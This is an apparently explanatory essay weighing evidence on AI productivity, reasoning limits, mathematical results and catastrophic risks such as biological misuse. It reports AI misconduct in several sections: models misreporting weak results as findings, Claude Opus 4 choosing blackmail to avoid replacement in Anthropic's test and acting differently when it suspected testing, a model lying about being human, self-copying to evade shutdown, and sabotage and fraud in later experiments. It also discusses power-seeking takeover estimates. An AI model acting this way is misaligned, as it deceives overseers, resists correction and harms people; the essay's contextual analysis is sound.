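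Becker and colleagues' trial could not show that AI slowed programmers in general, even in 2025. It had only 16 participants, and people who know a project very well have less to gain from AI than newcomers do. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited practice with AI tools.

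In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which used AI tools from late 2025. Developers who returned from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped developers up, perhaps by much more than it measured, because some developers and tasks never entered the experiment. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for a third of their tasks, all equally long, and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 17% of the developer's total time. But if the developer keeps those tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial will find no saving. METR decided to redesign the study because this problem had become severe.

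Self-reports give much larger figures. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. The 2025 slowdown is out of date as a claim about current AI, but the threefold speed-up is self-reported rather than measured.

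### More code than software

Other researchers have counted what programmers produce instead of timing them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up AI tools with similar developers and compared their output. The number of code changes developers saved rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once they also had agents they direct step by step, and by 180% once they had agents that work alone.

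Finished software increased much less than coding activity. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the 180% rise in coding activity led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the gap to the steps that still depend on people. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the formula economists normally use for such cases, if the two contribute equally at the start,

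output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, each as a multiple of its starting level. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output grows by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by just 26%, until people either did more or handed over more of the steps. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how a near-tripling of code can produce a modest increase in software.

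Code review is one of those steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They did, as measured by pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, with AI writing about 90% of them, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

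The company coped mainly by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, although a company that reviews its code less may take longer to find faults.

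A programmer who claims that AI has doubled their output may therefore be right about the amount of code they write, but so far their employer seems to get much less than twice as much useful software.

### Whether AI could do Epoch AI's work

Epoch AI tested how much of its own work it could hand over to AI models, using tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For each task, Epoch listed the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet and scored each model by the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

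In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues consider a 65% score a failed task, because an employee who submitted the same work would have to revise it. The average therefore doesn't mean that AI can do two thirds of the work. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it will do so 60% of the time. A model's score can thus rise for years with little practical effect, and then a small further increase can make the model good enough to use unsupervised.

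Some of the failures were basic errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. However, Epoch had to remove a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

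Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same average in the October test, though GPT-6 Astra led on the index by 166 to 164. A company choosing between leading models would have learned little from the index about which would do this work better.

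The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a risk for companies that let AI review what AI has written, as the company with 802 developers increasingly did.

Epoch is an unusual employer and AI research is not a typical office job, so a travel agency or a tax office might get higher or lower scores. Two of the Claude models did match a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre, so whether a model's work is good enough depends on whom the employer would otherwise pay.

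### Inventing a training method

Predictions that AI will soon speed up its own development depend on whether it can do original research. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent an AI training method that worked as well as one people had recently devised. Neither model had seen the human method, and each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find its own.

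Epoch measured how much of the human method's improvement each model achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They already had information about the human method, so their higher scores may reflect prior knowledge more than an ability to invent. Tests of this kind soon become unreliable measures of invention, because each new model's training data is likely to include the answer.

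*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents worked on two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. The article attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgement, and leaves open whether more targeted training could fix this fairly quickly.

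This is a small sample, covering one unpublished training method and two research questions. It is still evidence against the claim that AI could already replace AI researchers in 2026, even though the same generation of models was breaking records on research-related benchmarks.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became a standard reference for people who think AI cannot reason. They tested "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The other puzzles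 involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as or better than the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight disks, which takes 255.

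Two findings suggested that the length of the task did not fully explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They also did no better when the prompt included a complete procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning, a limitation that is easy to overlook given the paper's title.

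Within days, Lawsen (2025) published *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, which argued that the experiment was at fault. The most embarrassing objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds k people can get at most 2k − 1 pairs across when k is less than four. The boat in the experiment held three, so six or more pairs could never cross, but Apple's simulator had marked the models wrong for not solving those cases. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed with only three pairs, which needs just 11 crossings.

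Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space or chose to stop early. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. This objection is right about the largest puzzles, which Apple also removed, but a lack of space can't explain the failures at eight disks, where a full solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. One model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But at eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40, well before any model would have needed to save space.

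Lawsen then asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. Several models did this with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows recall rather than reasoning. They compared accepting a program to letting a student use software in an integration exam. Their reply is fair if the question is how well a model reasons unaided, but the program is still a good answer for someone who just wants the puzzle solved.

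### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

A model's success rate can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of completing a solution of L moves is p^L.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
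| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will usually solve the puzzle with five disks but almost never with eight, because eight disks take many more moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as in Apple's experiment, and the collapse fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

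This explains much of the Hanoi result but not everything Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it broke the rules of the river-crossing puzzle by about the fourth crossing. A constant small error rate cannot produce both results. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few examples of river-crossing puzzles with three or more pairs, which would make the early failure a real weakness on unfamiliar problems.

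The weakness persisted in later models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Accuracy again fell steeply past a certain difficulty, often by more than half. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests that the models rely on rules of thumb. But the table shows that accuracy can drop abruptly even when reliability per step is constant, so the shape of the drop alone can't show whether a model is reasoning.

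*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested still newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on problems of increasing depth. Without tools, they got 10 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 right at depth 15. At depth 255 they got 1 and 0 right out of 100, about what guessing would achieve. When a model could write and run code, 44 of 50 attempts succeeded. So leading models still fail at long chains of exact steps without tools, but this doesn't mean AI can't solve such problems, because most products people would use for them can run code.

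### Ten "unsolved" problems that already had solutions

Unsolved mathematics problems offer a stricter test of the belief that a chatbot can only repeat its training text, because they have no existing solution to repeat. But confirming that nobody has ever solved a problem is difficult.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff overstated what GPT-5 had achieved in mathematics. According to Fortune (2025), Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that other researchers at the company repeated the claim. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, ranging from trivial to very deep. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the ten problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marks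 a problem as open when he does not know of a solution, even if someone has found one. Weil deleted his post.

Forgotten papers are hard to find, so GPT-5 had done something useful, but most readers would have understood Weil to mean that it had produced new proofs. Less than three months later, a claim of that kind was true, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes.

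| Date | Claim | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 found solutions to ten unsolved problems | It had found existing papers |
| December 25, 2025 | AI solved Problem 333 | Erdős had published a solution in 1977 |
| January 4, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728 | Nobody found an earlier solution, and software verified the proof |
| May 20, 2026 | An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture | Nine leading mathematicians discussed and confirmed the result |

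Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, were responsible for both the Christmas mistake and the January success. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Anyone who had used the obvious prompt would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

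Erdős's unit distance conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed it. An OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top journal "without any hesitation". Within weeks, mathematicians had improved on the result, and four of them had used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

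### The 2026 wave of results

AI then resolved more famous problems. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and others verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). The Millennium Prize result, which the median AI researcher had expected in about 2054, came in September.

On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open math problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model. Of these results, 63% were complete solutions and another 27% solved special cases. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a full proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Each result took roughly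 three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro account.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. Less than two weeks later, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than were solved from 1992 through 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. Some of the 32 solutions came from people who relied heavily on AI, so the count measures what mathematicians and AI achieved together.

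These results refute the literal claim that language models can only repeat their training data. People who defend a weaker version often say AI is good only at searching for counterexamples, which takes persistence more than insight. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share of counterexamples, 21%, among the AI results in OpenAI's release.

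A more interesting version of the claim is that the models recombine methods that people invented, and many of the new proofs do. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions to seemingly unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and recalled the common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If recombining known methods counts as repetition, then most human mathematics is repetition too, and the claim no longer identifies a limit of AI.

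The same figures show that a single failure proves little. OpenAI's model produced a result for about 9% of the 4,000 problems it attempted. A mathematician who tried one of them at random would very likely have seen the model fail, even though it was producing more new mathematics that day than any person ever had.

The proofs also do not show that AI can do other work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expects some to emerge once people understand the ideas. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them. A computer cannot check a research plan or a chart in the same way, and the models Epoch tested did badly at both in the month of OpenAI's release.

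### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses a current model, but published research often doesn't. An April 2026 paper by Utsho and colleagues included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 14 months old by then. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated, the best models can do tasks about 11 times as long after 14 months. In November 2026, a reader of Hong and colleagues' article made a similar mistake when he cited a test in which the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of 240 real freelance projects. He was comparing Epoch's latest results with those of GPT-5, a model from 2025.

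A test should use the task people care about, under normal conditions. A manager who wants more software should count releases and usage instead of lines of code. Someone who wants to know whether AI can plan a long sequence of moves should let it run programs, unless they are specifically testing reasoning without them.

Tests of AI performance should also include a human comparison. Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the same puzzles, so their results can't show how many people could write out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without an error. The choice of people matters too, since the Claude models that matched Epoch's contractor fell short of its employees. Open problems in mathematics already provide a demanding comparison, because every person who tried them had failed.

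People who repeat this result should include its date, because a statement such as "In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well" will stay true. The claim that "AI slows programmers down" was too broad even then, and METR's follow-up suggests that it had stopped being true of many of the same developers within a year.

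## Evidence on the catastrophic risks that safety advocates stress

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% had little or no concern.

Campaigners can fairly cite this result as evidence that many people share their worry, but it doesn't show whether the public overestimates the danger. The question asked about something that could "potentially" happen, and a person who gives human extinction a 1% chance may reasonably be very concerned about it. The median AI researcher has given outcomes that bad at least a 5% chance. Concern would be an error if it rested on a false belief, such as the belief that a chatbot has already blackmailed its makers, but a yes-or-no count of worried people doesn't show whether it does.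 Asking for probabilities would help only a little, because people's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on the answer format.

In the poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Researchers have run experiments on both risks. The best evidence on misuse concerns biological weapons, and the best-known experiment on AI agents is a simulated blackmail scenario.

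### What chatbots added to a search engine

Safety advocates worry that AI could help people with little training make a dangerous pathogen. An influential early warning came from a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. Soice and colleagues, who ran it, concluded that language models would make such pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory experience. But they had no comparison group using a search engine, so they could not tell what the chatbots had added. They also did not test whether anyone could do the laboratory work.

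Studies with a comparison group found much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two. OpenAI gave 100 participants either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and found that GPT-4 improved the accuracy of their answers mildly at most, with no statistically significant difference. The research organisation RAND had teams plan imaginary attacks and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were with and without AI. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the existing studies and judged the field to be young and often speculative.

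Claims in 2024 that chatbots were already giving novices dangerous help went beyond the evidence. The evidence better supported critics who replied that chatbots added little to what a search engine provided, but it covered only the models of that time and only written answers and plans.

### A threshold crossed about five years early

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants estimated the risk for 2028, then again assuming that AI had reached certain abilities.

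| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards on AI models and legally required screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

Most of the specialists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030. According to the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the specialists had clearly underestimated AI.

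The risk of an epidemic rose fivefold in April 2025 only if the experts were right about how much the test result mattered, and a later survey suggests that other specialists saw it differently. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the same year, 2028, after AI had passed the test. Their median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different samples, so the lower figure does not prove that anybody changed their mind. But a campaigner who quotes the 1.5% as experts' current estimate is ignoring the later survey.

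### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public test of whether high scores translate into practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the only training they received was in safety. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off.

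Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict what share of each group would complete the three main tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated what beginners could do with AI, although experts in the earlier survey had underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test. The two errors are compatible, because doing well on a test is different from helping a beginner do the work. The virologists mostly overestimated the beginners themselves, expecting almost a third to succeed without any AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

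The result is quite uncertain because so few people finished. Four of 77 succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, and the confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Participants with AI did get further on nearly every intermediate step. On one basic task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though no effect was also plausible.

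During the trial, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote for METR that the results showed current risk to be lower than most experts had inferred from test scores, but warned that the trial covered only one danger, AI's help to novices in the laboratory, and that trials of whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run.

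### Whether newer models would help more

Sceptics often explain the result by "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better chatbots will make little difference.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reanalysed the trial's records with researchers at RAND and found that bad advice was also to blame. One task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people went on to finish the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so a lack of hands-on skill explains fewer of the failures than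 the original analysis suggested. The AI models had often given wrong answers at the planning stage, and they found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

Another SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), goes further, arguing that critics lump together basic laboratory skills, which beginners can learn in weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. The Active Site trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Yet more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the three main tasks, even with the right equipment, because combining the skills without help is much harder than learning each one.

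AI's advantage is already clearer when people work only on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks as those with only the internet. The claim that a chatbot is no more useful than a search engine was defensible in 2024 but is now out of date. No laboratory trial yet supports the claim that AI lets anybody make a biological weapon. Nobody has published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, and the forecasters expected one to find a success rate of only 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030.

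Trials of novices are also weak evidence about people who are already scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which researchers had used its Claude models for biology that could have military uses. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked outside experts whether the company had caught a weapons programme. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the evidence. Some of the researchers had hidden their location to reach the models, but Koblentz pointed out that ordinary scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable might do the same. Still, the cases show that trained people want AI's help with sensitive research.

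### The simulated blackmail

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long safety report. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails indicating that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*). The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. They designed the scenario to leave it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and in most runs it chose blackmail. When it had ethical ways to argue for its survival, it generally preferred them.

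Nolan's article describes all of this, but its headline doesn't mention that the engineer, the affair and the company were invented. Other headlines generalised from a single scenario, such as the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the rate, 84% of runs, in its headline but also left out the setting. The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, says models "issued blackmail threats against engineers" and calls this "unexpected autonomy". Siddell's *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (2026) blamed the model's behaviour on too much science fiction.

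No survey has measured how many readers concluded that an AI had blackmailed a real person. But prominent speakers have left out the test conditions when describing similar experiments. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and lied about being human. Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and prompted it when it lost track. In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid being shut down. Quanta Magazine traces the story to an experiment in which researchers had ordered the model to pursue its goal "at all cost".

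The 84% is also easy to misuse as a measure of risk. A person's chance of being blackmailed by an AI assistant is

chance of blackmail = chance that such a situation arises × chance that the model then chooses blackmail

and the test estimated only the second factor, in a setting designed to make it high. If one assistant in a million ever faced a comparable situation, fewer than one in a million would blackmail anybody. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude 4 You*, thought that the behaviour was almost impossible to produce without trying, that the story had spread badly out of context, and that the result was still a warning sign.

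Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss the test as role-play. In a follow-up study in June 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. What a model writes isn't a reliable guide to what it has computed, but these figures don't support the assumption that it would behave better outside a test. Whether the AI was playing a part would also matter little to a victim. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who rejects the idea that these systems want to survive, told Quanta Magazine that a role-playing model with access to someone's bank account could still do catastrophic damage.

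Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not prepared the models to act as agents with access to email and other tools. They suggest that the model treated its instructions in the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Training on examples of the model advising users on their own ethical problems reduced misbehaviour on this kind of test to about zero.

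If the behaviour came from a deep desire to survive, it would be surprising for a small set of advice conversations to remove it. But a model can learn to pass one test without becoming safe in general. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has had a blackmail rate of zero on the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other experimental scenarios. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that developers could release a model without knowing how it would behave under pressure, but it gives little reason to think that chatbots today want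 to live or will threaten their users.

### Major harm, as LEAP defines it

The ninth LEAP survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered larger harms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause a major harm event by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%.

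These figures cover any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, so they could easily be misread as showing that most experts expect an AI catastrophe. A single bus crash or chemical plant failure could qualify if AI caused it. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The experts' estimates were far lower for a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

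| AI-caused event | Median expert's probability |
| --- | --- |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2050, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 1% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 5% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the threshold of 50 deaths. Even that many deaths would not be extinction, so none of these numbers measures existential risk. Humanity could also permanently lose control of its future without many people dying, so estimates of existential risk don't measure the risk of mass death either.

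The public also expected AI to cause less harm than the specialists did. A person can be concerned about human survival, like 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents, and still think it unlikely that AI will cause a disaster that kills 50 people. The public panel may be underestimating the risk, but the question will stay open until such an event happens or 2050 ends. It could resolve much sooner than the questions about extinction. The median expert thought that if such an event happens at all, there is an even chance it happens by 2035. Combined with the 62% chance of such an event, that gives a 31% chance of one in the next nine years.

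### Why nobody can yet score 1% against 25%

The leaders who answered the February 2026 summit survey gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Many other informed people would say 1% or less. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong, which raises the question of whose track record is better.

Suppose Anna gives an existential catastrophe a 1% chance by 2100 and Ben gives it 25%, and each spreads the risk evenly over 75 years. Anna then gives humanity a 99.9% chance of getting through the next ten years, and Ben gives it 96.2%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare their forecasts. If it hasn't happened by 2036, an observer who started out thinking Anna and Ben equally likely to be right should favour Anna by only 51% to 49%. Even if humanity reaches 2100 safely, the observer should favour her by only 57%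 to 43%, because Ben had put the chance of survival at 75%.

Forecasts of existential catastrophe can't be checked against thousands of outcomes, as rain forecasts can, so researchers have tested whether accuracy on questions that resolve sooner is related to views on existential risk. In the 2022 tournament, they found almost no relationship between the two. Parry and colleagues looked for a similar link in biology. The 15 people who had best predicted the Active Site trial gave a large outbreak in 2028 a median chance of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. That difference is small for a group whose middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

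Near-term questions can help show which camp is right only when the two camps answer them differently. If Anna thinks AI agents will stay easy to control and Ben expects them to begin escaping from companies' computers within five years, one of them will soon look wrong. But if they expect the same next five years and disagree about what happens once AI is far more capable than people, no earlier result can show who is right.

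### Thorstad's case that the risks are exaggerated

The philosopher David Thorstad has examined the reasons behind high estimates of catastrophic risk to try to show that the estimates are mistaken. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a long series on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, he argues that prominent estimates from the EA movement have too little evidence behind them. He considers Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from climate change.

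He also examines a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. The report is more explicit about its reasoning than most. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each the chance of one step given that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
| --- | --- |
| People become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
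| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | About 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Thorstad focuses on the claim that AI systems with a wide range of goals would seek power. He accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but argues that this is far from showing that AI systems would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity.

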